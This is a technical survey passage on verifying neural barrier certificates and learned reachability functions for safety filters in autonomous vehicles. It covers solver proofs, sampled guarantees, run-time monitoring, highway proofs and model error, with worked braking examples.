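The backup policy is fixed in all of these experiments on the Cersyve-9 tasks, so training can make the proof succeed only by shrinking the region. Sometimes it is better to change the policy. For example, if the braking car's backup policy brakes at only 4 m/s², it should brake harder.

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained the controller and the barrier together. Both networks appear in the same loss because the barrier's rate of change depends on what the controller does, so training can remove a violation by changing either network. Training continues until the loss is zero at every sampled state, and an SMT solver then attempts the proof.

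If the proof fails, Zhao and colleagues raise the tolerances in the loss rather than adding counterexamples, so the next pair of networks has to satisfy the conditions by a wider margin. In one of their examples, a controller steers a car that moves at constant speed along a straight path. The first pair of networks failed the proof, but the second passed after Zhao and colleagues raised the minimum rate at which the barrier must fall near its boundary from zero to 0.01.

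The controllers had 5 neurons and the barriers 10, for systems with two or three state variables. The proofs took 5 to 15 seconds with two variables, and 22 and 101 minutes in the two cases with three. These figures are from 2021 and reflect the solver more than joint training, which could equally well use a faster verifier.

A controller trained only for safety can drive poorly. The steering controller kept the car within the permitted 5 units of the path but let it settle well away from the centre, so Zhao and colleagues had to add more loss terms to bring it back. The barrier also needs to separate only a given set of starting states from the unsafe ones, so the loss does not reward the network for certifying a larger region.

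### How the loop fails

Yang and colleagues list four ways in which their loop can end without a useful certificate, and their own comparisons contain an example of each or something close to it:

- The search keeps finding counterexamples until the rounds run out, and the solver never starts. The search may be too slow, or training on new violations may undo what the network learned from old ones. With the older search that returns to the boundary after every step, four of the nine tasks reached the limit of 100,000 rounds.
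- The search finds nothing, but every proof attempt turns up another counterexample. The robot arm came through this phase only at the fifteenth attempt.
- The proof takes too long. Without the penalty on linear pieces, the quadrotor, the cart pole and the robot dog all exceeded two hours.
- The value becomes positive everywhere and the region disappears, as it did for the robot arm when the loss did not include entering states.

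They expect all four to become more common as the number of state variables grows.

Any of these can happen even when a valid certificate exists. For the braking car, 2.5v − d is valid up to 20 m/s, and a ReLU network with two neurons can represent it exactly. But training starts from random weights and follows the slope of a loss, and it may end at an empty region. So a failed run is not evidence that the backup policy is unsafe.

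An engineer can try again with new starting weights, a different policy or a larger network. On the pendulum, Clement and colleagues doubled the width of both layers to 64 neurons, and the average number of rounds fell from 1,563 to 496, with slightly higher coverage. They tried this only with two state variables. With more variables, the wider network's extra linear pieces could make the proof itself run out of time.

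## Statistical guarantees and checks made while driving

The solvers in the previous sections verified certificates for systems with at most six state variables, but a model of three cars that only steer has nine. For larger systems, engineers can estimate how often a certificate fails, bound the error in its values, or check it during the drive over only the next few seconds.

### What random tests can support

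Random tests can bound the share of states that violate a certificate's conditions, but they cannot prove that the certificate is valid. If N independent tests find no violation, then with 95 per cent confidence this share is at most about 3/N, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a million tests.

A filter that checks its certificate ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. The chance that at least one of them meets a violation is no larger than the sum of the individual chances, which is known as the union bound:

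36,000 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.11.

Reducing this to one in a million per hour would take about 10¹¹ tests. At a million states a second, the tests would take about 30 hours, so their number is not the main obstacle for a small network.

The main obstacle is that the bound holds only for states that follow the sampled distribution, and a car under a safety filter does not visit states uniformly. The original braking candidate shows how large the difference can be. Only about one in 900 random states breaks its invariance condition. But if a car approaches the obstacle at 10 m/s, the filter hands over to the brakes within the last metre before the boundary, and the failing strip takes up 46 cm of that metre. The handover therefore falls on a violation in 46 per cent of approaches, about 400 times as often as random sampling suggests. (With this candidate the car still stops in time, but other networks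 may fail in more dangerous places.)

Engineers could instead sample recorded traffic, but consecutive states in a recording are not independent, and the recorded distribution no longer applies once the filter changes how the car drives.

### Shifting the learned value

A more useful test simulates the whole manoeuvre, because a state that leaves the region for one step may still be harmless. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, apply such a test to DeepReach networks and correct the network by a single number δ. In the sign convention used here, the corrected region contains the states with V_θ(x) < −δ. Their procedure finds δ as follows:

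1. Draw N random states from the current region, which at first is the whole state space.
2. Simulate the controller derived from the network from each state until the end time T.
3. If any run violates the constraint, set −δ to the lowest learned value among the starting states of the failed runs, and repeat with new samples. If no run fails, stop.

For example, if three runs fail from starting states with learned values of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the new region contains only states with values below −0.4. The procedure usually stopped after three or four rounds.

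The guarantee has two parameters. With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the final region is unsafe, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

Lin and Bansal chose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 runs per round. Such a small β makes a misleadingly good sample very unlikely, even over many rounds, and it adds relatively few runs because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. But halving the violation share ε doubles the number of runs.

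They first tested the method on a car with three state variables that has to steer around a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. They deliberately stopped training early, and the correction was 0.37 m, more than the obstacle's radius. Most of the network's errors occurred at one heading, but the correction removed states from the safe region at every heading. When they sorted the states into ten groups by predicted risk and corrected each group separately, the volume of the safe region grew by 35 per cent. With a fully trained network, the correction was slightly negative, so the safe region could grow.

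For three cars with nine state variables, the correction removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set. In a check of a million new starting states, five still led to a collision. This is far below the permitted thousand, but with a valid certificate there would have been none. The cars in this model drive at constant speed and cooperate to avoid each other, so the result doesn't cover a driver who behaves badly.

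### Accepting some failures

A single failed run with a very low learned value can remove a large part of the region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among N runs. The share of unsafe states is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share were ε. With k = 0 and β = 0.05, the formula reduces to the 3/N rule above. Lin and Bansal derive the same result using both scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation imposes a condition on a random sample of states instead of on all of the infinitely many states, and conformal prediction sets an error margin from the errors on examples the network did not see in training.

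For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. Whether the larger volume justifies the weaker guarantee depends on the use. If a car had to rely on its backup policy from 10,000 random starting states, the weaker guarantee would allow up to 2.6 failures on average.

They also retrained the networks on simulated outcomes, weighting errors on the cautious side one-thousandth as heavily as other errors. The table gives the safe volume at ε = 10⁻⁴.

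| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) uses the same kind of correction and describes the uncorrected region as only a candidate safe set. Even the corrected region is not a certificate as defined by the two conditions, because a few of its states may be unsafe, nobody knows which ones, and the simulations end at time T.

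### Proving how wrong the network is

A solver can also prove a limit on the network's error, and the designer can then enlarge the unsafe set by that amount. DeepReach trains on a differential equation that a network satisfies only approximately. Suppose a solver proves, for all states and times, that V_θ is at least h and that

∂V_θ/∂t + min_u max_d ∇V_θ · f(x, u, d) ≤ δ.

If the vehicle always applies the input that minimises the left side, V_θ rises by at most δ per second, whatever the disturbance. A vehicle that starts with V_θ ≤ −δT therefore keeps V_θ ≤ 0 until time T, and since h never exceeds V_θ, it meets the constraint throughout. For the braking car at 20 m/s, which takes 2.5 seconds to stop, a proved δ of 0.1 m/s adds 25 cm to the required gap of 25 m.

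*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses dReal to bound the error of a learned value function. If dReal proves that the network is within ε₁ of the correct value at the end time and that its error in the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is at most ε₂ everywhere, then the learned value differs from the true one by at most ε₁ + ε₂T, where T is the time horizon. If dReal finds a state with a larger error, training continues with a tenth of the samples near that state.

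The worked example is a double integrator with a network of 16 sine neurons and T = 1. The solver confirmed a bound of 0.30 on the total error in 23 minutes. It refuted a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds, but confirmed it in 46 minutes after three more minutes of training. The best proved bound was 0.243, which took another 92 minutes, and further training could not reduce the error below 0.2187. Values inside the starting set range only from −0.5 to 0, so the proved error bound is about half of that range. This guarantee is much stronger than a sampled one, but so far it covers only a very small network and the bound is coarse.

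Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, make the network lean towards caution during training. In the convention used here, they write the learned value as

V_θ = h + τ · softplus(network output),

where τ is the time remaining and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. V_θ therefore never falls below h, whatever the weights are, so the constraint condition needs no checking. The loss then pushes the left side of the inequality above to a small margin below zero. Additional terms keep the network from marking every state as unsafe.

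This training method worked well. The inequality with δ = 0 failed at 1 to 3 per cent of sampled points, compared with 25 to 52 per cent for DeepReach and a newer variant of it. But for systems with nine and thirteen state variables, Givens and colleagues could only estimate δ from 200,000 random points. With 99.9 per cent confidence, their δ holds on 99 per cent of the domain, but the shift by δT is valid only if δ holds everywhere. They acknowledge that the result is not a formal certificate.

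Their simulations show that errors at under one per cent of states can matter. In a pursuit between two aircraft with six state variables, the learned value was conservative at 99.4 per cent of states. Yet when runs started from states known to be safe, 7.8 per cent of those with the filter ended in a collision against a trained adversary, compared with 9.8 per cent for DeepReach and 16 per cent without a filter. The adversary probably drives the aircraft towards the few states where the learned value is wrong, which random sampling rarely selects.

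### Certain bounds on a probability

An unfinished proof can also bound the probability of a violation. When branch and bound stops early, it leaves proved, refuted and undecided boxes. If the proved boxes hold 99.8 per cent of the probability and the refuted ones 0.05 per cent, the probability of a violation is between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent. The calculation uses no random sample, so these bounds don't need a confidence level.

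In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) refine bounds on the probability that a network violates a requirement until they are tight enough to show whether that probability is acceptable. On networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. They tested robustness and fairness, not safety certificates, although a certificate condition has a form the method can handle. The result depends on an assumed input distribution, so the probability of violation is different for a car that visits states with other frequencies.

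The table compares these guarantees with a full proof. Any share of states refers to the distribution that the engineer has chosen.

| Method | Chance that the claim is false | States that may fail | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of both conditions | none | none | unlimited |
| Proved error limit (Solanki and colleagues) | none | none | up to T |
| Proved probability limit (Boetius and colleagues) | none | at most a proved share | depends on the condition |
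| Random simulations (Lin and Bansal) | at most β | at most a share ε | up to T |
| Sampled error in the equation (Givens and colleagues) | at most 0.001 | no proved limit | none |

### Checking the certificate on the road

A full proof covers many states that a particular car will never visit. The six-variable grid from the first section has 10¹² points, while a single path through it needs only about 100. Nobody knows the path in advance, but over a few seconds the car can reach only a small part of the space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built a monitor that checks the certificate only in this part. Their version for ReLU barrier functions repeats these steps:

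1. Compute a region that contains every state the vehicle can reach within the lookahead time, given the dynamics and the input limits. The monitor does not need to know how the controller works.
2. If no state in this region violates the constraint, let the vehicle continue.
3. Otherwise, search the line between the present state and a violating one for a linear piece that contains part of the certificate's boundary. Check the barrier condition on this piece and then on neighbouring pieces, as far as the region extends.
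4. If the condition fails on any piece, raise an alarm and start the fail-safe.

The proof must account for timing. Let Δ be the time between observations and h the warning time that the fail-safe needs. Each check must cover the next 2Δ + h and finish within Δ. One Δ passes during the calculation and another before the next result arrives, which leaves h for the fail-safe.

In the case study, a satellite must stay within a permitted zone as it approaches another satellite. The system has six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a solver checking the full region had not reached a decision after two hours. The monitor found violations of this network's conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 164 runs with a lookahead of 20 seconds. These violations are faults in the certificate, not accidents, and some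 may be at states the satellite would never have entered.

The average check took less than 16 milliseconds in every configuration, even with a lookahead of 20 seconds. That is promising for a car, but the theorem requires every check to finish on time, and an average cannot show that they all do. Henzinger and colleagues also expect checks to take longer near the boundary of the certified region, where more linear pieces need checking and the vehicle has the least time.

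A successful check by the monitor guarantees nothing beyond its lookahead, so a car can pass one check and fail the next when it is already too late to stop. A fully proved certificate rules this out, because a car inside its region always has a safe action left.

The braking car shows how long the lookahead has to be. At 20 m/s with Δ = 0.1 s and h = 1 s, the monitor checks 1.2 seconds ahead, or 24 m. It can raise an alarm only once the obstacle is within 24 m, but the car needs 25 m to stop, so the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s or more. With h = 1.25 s, the monitor checks 29 m ahead. The car may travel 2 m before the next observation and another 2 m during the calculation, which leaves exactly the 25 m it needs to stop.

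When an alarm comes too late, no verified action can prevent the collision, though braking can still reduce the impact speed. Henzinger and colleagues regard this limit as a basic problem of run-time monitoring. The backup-based filters from the first section avoid this problem because every command they allow comes with a simulated stop that has passed the check. If the next check fails or does not finish, the car carries out that stop.

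## What has been proved for driving tasks

A complete proof applies only to one vehicle model, and the models researchers have verified for driving are small and leave out much of what a car does on a road. For each result, the model therefore matters as much as the percentage of states certified.

### Lane keeping at constant speed

The lane-keeping task of Yang and colleagues is the nearest thing to an ordinary road car in their benchmark. Its four state variables are the lateral position y, the heading angle φ, the sideways velocity v_y and the turn rate ω. The front wheel angle is the only input. The forward speed v_x is a constant, and the lateral position follows

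y_{t+1} = y_t + (v_x φ_t + v_y) Δt.

At 20 m/s, a heading error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) moves the car sideways at 1 m/s. The sideways force on each axle is a fixed stiffness times the slip angle, the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels. The constraint keeps y and φ within fixed limits on a straight road.

These equations are linear, so the mixed-integer program could use them directly, and the final proof took 1.4 seconds. The certificate covers 75 per cent of the states from which the backup policy keeps the car in its lane.

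The same simplifications limit the result. The proof holds for only one speed; at 30 m/s the same heading error produces a drift of 1.5 m/s, so the certificate would need a new proof. The equations also divide by v_x, so the model can't describe a car that stops. The modelled tyre force grows in proportion to the slip angle without limit, whereas a real tyre loses grip beyond a certain angle. The model includes no other traffic, and Yang and colleagues tested the certificate only on these equations.

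### A racing car at one-tenth scale

Clement and colleagues put a verified certificate on a physical vehicle, a 1:10-scale racing car called RoboRacer. Its task is to follow a path while avoiding obstacles. The state consists of the lateral error e_y, the heading error e_ψ, and the free room on the left and on the right. Speed doesn't appear, because the model advances by distance travelled, in steps of 5 cm. Per metre of travel,

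e_y′ = e_ψ and e_ψ′ = u, with |u| ≤ 0.31 per metre,

where u is the curvature that the car steers in addition to that of the path. The car has to stay inside the free corridor with a heading error of at most 0.40 radians.

These equations have the same form as those of the braking car, with heading error in place of speed, lateral room in place of the gap, and distance in place of time. A car that steers back as hard as it can drifts sideways by e_ψ²/(2 × 0.31) before it is parallel to the path again, which is 26 cm at the largest permitted heading error. The largest safe set in this model therefore has a simple formula, and a neural network isn't strictly needed to find it. The experiment is better evidence that the whole process works, from training to deployment, than that it works on problems without such a formula.

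The backup policy here is a linear controller that steers towards the centre of the corridor. Over three training runs, the certificates cover an average of 61.6 per cent of the states from which this policy is safe, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points. Training and proof took 29 minutes, while the earlier method had not produced a certificate after 150 minutes.

Clement and colleagues then used the certificate as a safety filter in a physics-based simulator. The normal controller followed a planned path around obstacles, and the simulator added a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbed both the perceived corridor and the heading. They ran five random obstacle layouts:

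| Controller | Runs with a collision | Commands overridden | Mean smallest clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal controller | 5 of 5 | 0% | −0.07 |
| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | 100% | −0.04 |
| Normal controller with filter | 0 of 5 | 58% | +0.68 |

The difference between five collisions and none is unlikely to be due to chance. But five runs are too few to estimate the filter's true collision rate precisely, since a filter that allowed a collision in 45 per cent of runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing all five without one. On average, the filter controlled the car for more than half of the drive, and its intervention rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

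The backup policy crashed in four runs even though a solver had proved it safe. The proof applies only to starting states inside the certified region, and it assumes that the corridor widths stay constant. When an obstacle comes into view, the corridor narrows at once, and a state that was well inside the region can end up outside it.

The filter has an extra rule for such cases: it brakes if the predicted state is outside the certified region or the car exceeds its operating limits. The rule is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover it because the model doesn't include speed and so can't represent braking. Clement and colleagues don't report how many of the interventions were braking, and they didn't test a normal controller with the braking rule but no certificate, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the certificate.

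They also drove the physical car on a track they had not used before. In a run without obstacles, it stayed close to its planned path. In a run with six obstacles, it passed some on the left and the others on the right, and returned towards the path. The planner chose the side, and the filter checked or replaced the steering commands. They report only one run of each kind and no comparison run without the filter, so this shows only that the certificate can run on a real vehicle.

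### Barriers with known leaks

Exact solvers need equations, and the better simulators of tyres and suspension don't provide any that a solver can use. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (Qin, Weng and Gao, 2022) therefore weakens the property to be proved. An almost-barrier function may violate the barrier condition on a fraction ε of the boundary's surface area.

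In one study, a steering and acceleration controller with two layers of 128 ReLU neurons was trained to follow a track, and a barrier network with 256 tanh neurons was then trained for that controller. All tests were in simulation, without obstacles or other cars.

| Vehicle model | Speed (m/s) | Variables in the barrier | Boundary certified | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic, no tyre slip | 30 | 3 | 99.05% | 50 |
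| Dynamic, with tyre slip | 10 | 2 | 86.4% | 440 |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 | 2 | 91.14% | 587 |

"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in the work of Yang and colleagues. The program covers the boundary with small grid cells and computes guaranteed limits on the barrier's slope in each cell. But it estimates the vehicle's motion from a few sampled transitions, assuming that second-order effects are tiny. If the motion changes sharply between samples, the limits can be wrong.

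A second weakness affects only the two harder models. Their barriers depend only on the distance from the track centre and the heading error. The program takes the missing values, such as sideways speed and turn rate, from the most similar state in recorded drives. A car in the same position that slides faster than in the recordings is outside the analysis. (The 99 per cent result has a different problem. Qin and colleagues themselves describe the kinematic model as usable only at low speed, and they ran it at 30 m/s.)

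Even with perfect estimates, a car could leave through the uncertified 1 per cent every time, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their relaxed condition no longer implies safety in the usual sense. The percentage isn't a crash probability. It also depends on the units, because measuring heading in degrees instead of radians stretches the state space in one direction and changes the ratio of the areas.

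The method identifies the cells it could not certify. One can work backwards from these to the states that might reach them within 50 time steps on the most sharply curved road, so that a monitor can call a human driver in time. This seems to me more useful than the percentage, provided that the cells marked as certified really are.

The comparison with other controllers is less informative, because the barrier was trained on states that the neural controller had visited, and states unlike these were labelled unsafe. Cars under two classical controllers left the barrier's region more often than cars under the neural controller. This shows that the classical controllers drive differently from the neural one, but not necessarily that they drive dangerously.

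### Certificates computed during the drive

Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, compute a new certificate every two seconds for the car's current state. They model the car with three state variables (two position coordinates and the heading) and two inputs (speed and turn rate). A trained neural network takes a box of possible starting states and returns the coefficients of a quadratic polynomial. If this polynomial is a valid barrier, it is zero or negative at every state the car can reach from the box.

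The work splits into a slow part at home and a fast part on the road:

1. Offline, an existing synthesis tool called FOSSIL computes thousands of proved barriers for different starting boxes. The network learns from these to guess the coefficients for new boxes. For the car, this took 10 hours and 5,414 barriers.
2. During the drive, the network proposes a barrier, and dReal checks it. If dReal cannot confirm that the reachable set avoids the obstacles, a second controller proposes a different manoeuvre, and the check starts again. If that fails too, the car stops.

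The network's guesses don't have to be right, because the check rejects wrong ones. The network is used for speed. When Abate and colleagues gave 100 cases directly to FOSSIL, it finished 78 within the two-second limit, and three still had no answer after 200 seconds. With the network, 99 per cent of the certificates arrived in time, and each took less than 0.7 seconds, including the check. The 78 and 99 per cent figures are shares of certificates produced on time, not of safe drives.

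The guarantee lasts for two seconds and holds only while the car stays inside a working region that the program constructs around simulated paths. The test was a simulation in which the obstacles were stationary boxes. The emergency stop is also easier than in reality, because the controller sets the speed directly and the modelled car can stop instantly. A real car braking at 8 m/s² from 10 m/s would travel another 6.25 m before stopping.

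### A highway proof with a formula as certificate

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a neural network to drive and a formula written by hand as the certificate. They proved the formula with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with decisions by a program.

Two cars drive on one straight lane. The automated car observes the other at irregular times, at most T seconds apart, and can always brake with a deceleration of at least b. The other car can accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits, up to a deceleration of c, which is at least as large as b. Let v be the speed of the automated car, w that of the car in front, and D the free gap between them. If both brake as assumed, the automated car stops in time when

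v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) − D < 0.

For a stationary obstacle, w is zero and the left side is the value function V of the braking car. For two moving cars at 20 m/s with b = 5 and c = 8 m/s², the gap must be more than 40 − 25 = 15 m.

This would be enough if the automated car were already braking. If it instead keeps an acceleration a until its next decision, it covers extra distance and may have more speed to lose. Provided that the car is still moving when T seconds are up, this adds

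(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

to the required gap. With T = 1 second, a car that holds its speed needs 35 m in this example, and one that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs about 44 m. The controller may choose any acceleration that passes this test. Otherwise it has to brake at b or harder.

KeYmaera X proved that a car that follows this rule and starts from a state where a crash is avoidable never hits the car in front. The proof has 21,068 steps and took 15 seconds. A second proof covers the case where another car approaches from behind and the automated car has to speed up to get away.

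### The networks failed, and the formula caught them

The highway proof applies to every controller that follows the rule, but a trained network may not follow it. Prebet and colleagues used a solver that accepts polynomial conditions to search for inputs at which their network breaks the rule. The solver found 14,917 regions of such inputs in 3.6 hours. When they simulated one state from each region, 538 runs ended in a crash, and 3,593 did when the front car braked hard.

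They traced the failure to the training simulator, where other cars rarely brake hard. They then trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where a car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at any step. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the solver still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and 8,713 of the states it returned led to a crash behind a braking car.

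In 40 of these runs, the car crashed even if it braked at once, which contradicts the proof. These crashes happened because the simulator advances the cars in coarse time steps, and they disappeared with finer steps. A larger mismatch, found before training, was that the simulator's default "brake" command only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s.

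The formula can also act as a safety filter. Prebet and colleagues tried two versions on the first network. One replaces any unsafe action with braking, and the other picks the network's highest-rated safe action. Without a filter, the network crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car, although every run began in a state from which it could have avoided the crash. It never crashed with either filter. All tests were in simulation, and the filters were written in ordinary Python, without the verified translation into machine code that the method can provide.

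### What a symbolic proof gains and requires

The table sets this work beside the learned certificates.

| Work | Vehicle model | Learned part | What the proof covers | Solver | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 variables, one speed, straight road | certificate | all certified states, unlimited time | mixed-integer program | no |
| Clement and colleagues | 4 variables, no speed, fixed corridor | certificate | all certified states, unlimited time | mixed-integer program | 1:10 scale |
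| Qin and colleagues | 3 or 5 variables, or a simulator | controller and certificate | 86 to 99% of the boundary, with estimated motion | interval bounds | no |
| Abate and colleagues | 3 variables, speed set directly | generator of certificates | 2 seconds, inside a working region | dReal | no |
| Prebet and colleagues | 2 cars, one straight lane | controller only | all permitted states, unlimited time | KeYmaera X | no |

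The main advantage of the symbolic proof is that it keeps b, c, T and the speed limit as variables. If worn brakes reduce the guaranteed deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², the engineer puts the new value into the formula, and the proof still holds. A learned certificate would have to be retrained and checked by the solver again. The symbolic proof also treats motion as continuous, so it covers the moments between time steps, and it allows the reaction time to vary during the drive.

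KeYmaera X checks each step of the argument, but Prebet and colleagues had to supply the property that stays true from one decision to the next, along with scripts that guide the prover. For two cars on a line, this property follows from school physics. Steering adds a second dimension and trigonometric functions, and the proof doesn't cover lane changes. More than half of the computing time for the front-car proof went into polynomial inequalities, which can become very hard as variables are added. Learned certificates are meant for models where nobody can write down such a property, but the driving examples verified so far mostly use simpler models.

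### Time-to-collision barriers

Traffic engineers use time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed, as a simple measure of danger. Barhoumi, Zaki and Tahar (2026), in *Formal Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles using Barrier Certificates*, build barrier certificates on this measure, check the safety conditions with SMT solvers, and add a controller that adapts the driving to these conditions. On datasets of real highway traffic, they report up to 40 per cent fewer events with a time to collision below 3 seconds, and no remaining conflicts in some lanes.

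Such a barrier is appealing because an engineer can read it. But even a 40 per cent reduction leaves most of the events, so the guarantee can't be that the time to collision always stays above 3 seconds in this traffic.

For the braking car approaching a stationary obstacle, a 3-second rule on its own amounts to the barrier τv − d from the first section with τ = 3 s. This barrier is valid up to 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. At 30 m/s it fails the invariance condition, although a car on its boundary has 90 m left and needs only 56 m to stop.

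Time to collision can overstate how safe it is to follow a moving car. Two cars driving 5 m apart at 30 m/s have an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car starts braking one second later, the gap has by then shrunk to 1 m and is closing at 8 m/s. The rear car can't avoid a crash by braking equally hard. A barrier based on time to collision therefore also needs a limit on how hard the front car may brake. The highway formula of Prebet and colleagues includes such a limit. For these two cars, with equal brakes and a reaction time of one second, it requires a gap of more than 30 m.

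## From the verified model to a real vehicle: model error, delay and perception

Every proof so far concerns a model. In a short theorem, Clement and colleagues set out what else has to be true before the guarantee carries over to a vehicle with a safety filter. It has three premises:

1. The certificate V satisfies both conditions for a network model f̂ of the vehicle under its backup policy.
2. At every state in the certified region, f̂ gives exactly the same next state as the true dynamics.
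3. The vehicle starts in the certified region.

The theorem concludes that the vehicle never leaves the region. Premise 3 starts the induction. At every step, a command that the filter allows has passed its check, and an override keeps the vehicle inside because of premises 1 and 2. (Clement and colleagues print the invariance condition with strict inequalities, which leaves out states where V is exactly zero. The version of Yang and colleagues, with ≤, covers them.)

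The set-up also assumes that the filter has access to the true state and to the true dynamics, which it uses to predict the effect of a normal command.

If the first premise fails, the backup policy can take the car out of the region. If the third fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, even with a perfect model. For example, a car at 20 m/s is already outside the region if an obstacle first comes into view 20 m ahead. The second premise is the hardest to meet, because no model matches a car exactly.

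### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

At 20 m/s with a gap of 27 m, the braking car has V = 25 − 27 = −2 under the assumed deceleration of 8 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 7 m/s², the car needs 400/14 = 28.6 m to stop, so the correct value is about +1.6. The car then hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s, even though it brakes all the way.

The filter detects this late because its computed value rises by only 12.5 cm per metre travelled as the car brakes, so it reaches zero after 16 m. By then the car is 11 m from the obstacle, moving at 13 m/s, and has been braking as hard as it can for about a second.

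One of the two points where model error can enter is the fitted network that replaces nonlinear equations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted networks don't match real robots exactly, but argue that their benchmark remains valid because each certificate can be treated as applying to the fitted system. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a car doesn't follow the fitted system. Tasks with linear equations, such as lane keeping, avoid this error.

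The equations may also describe the vehicle inaccurately. Clement and colleagues' model of their small racing car is linear, but it assumes small angles and tyres that don't slip. Engineers have to measure the difference between the equations and the vehicle, because a solver can bound only the difference between a network and its equations.

### A margin for model error

Clement and colleagues suggest, but do not carry out, a margin that would absorb errors in f̂. Suppose the true next state f(x) is never further than ε from the predicted one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The solver then has to prove a stricter invariance condition:

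V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f̂(x)) ≤ −Lε.

For the true next state, it follows that

V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + Lε ≤ −Lε + Lε = 0.

The vehicle is still inside the region, so the same assumption holds at the next step and the errors don't accumulate. If the filter also checks normal commands with an imperfect model, that check needs the same threshold of −Lε.

The repaired braking function fails if the brakes can deliver anything from 7 to 8 m/s². After a step of 0.1 s, the speed may be 0.1 m/s higher than predicted and the gap half a centimetre shorter. The function's steepest slope is 2.5 m per m/s, so its value may be 2.5 × 0.1 + 0.005 ≈ 0.26 m higher than predicted, which exceeds its proved margin of 4 cm. Steeper slopes fix this, but they also increase L, which raises the required margin to 0.29 m.

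| Two-piece certificate | Gap required at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| Brakes deliver exactly 8 m/s² | 37.5 |
| One margin of 0.29 m for all moving states | 43.6 |
| Solver checks every deceleration from 7 to 8 m/s² | 41.9 |

The margin can't apply to a car stopped on the boundary, because the car stays in the same state, where V is 0, not −0.29. Weak brakes don't move a stopped car, so ε can be zero there, but the engineer must then justify a bound that varies with the state.

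The last row is a robust certificate. It treats the uncertain quantity as a disturbance w with fixed limits and requires V(f(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every permitted w. For the braking car, this adds one input variable to the solver's problem and no extra neurons. The robust certificate is less cautious than the general margin because it takes into account how weak brakes affect the motion, whereas the general margin uses only the size of the error. An engineer who doesn't know where the error comes from has to use the general margin.

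Both guarantees depend on the limits being right. ε has to cover the fitted network's largest error in the region, not just its average error. Measurements on a real car can support a value for ε, but like random tests, they can miss the largest error. An icy road would also take the braking force far outside the range in this example.

### Delay

A car keeps moving while its computer processes an image and its brakes build up pressure. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, V = −5. If braking begins 0.5 s later, the car has by then travelled 10 m and V has risen to +5.

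The filter can correct for a known delay by predicting where the car will be when the new command takes effect. Clement and colleagues did this for the 0.11 s steering delay in their simulator by applying the previously issued command to the model and evaluating the filter at the predicted state. This is the right state to test because a new command can't affect any earlier one. If the delay is constant and the prediction exact, the induction works for the predicted states as it did for the present ones. An inexact prediction requires another margin, and the filter can't prevent a violation during the first delay.

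If the car holds a constant speed v until it brakes, a delay of τ seconds adds vτ to the required gap. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.5 s brings the gap to 35 m. If the car is still carrying out an earlier command to accelerate at 2 m/s², it travels 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s during the delay, so it needs 37.8 m. The highway formula of Prebet and colleagues gives the same figure when its longest reaction time is 0.5 s.

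### An estimated state

A filter in a car works with an estimate x̂ of the state, computed from sensor data. Suppose x̂ is never further than η from the true state x. The filter may then allow a normal command only if it leads into the certified region from every state within η of x̂. The backup policy also acts on the estimate, so the solver has to prove that

V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x, π(x̂))) ≤ 0 for every x̂ within η of x.

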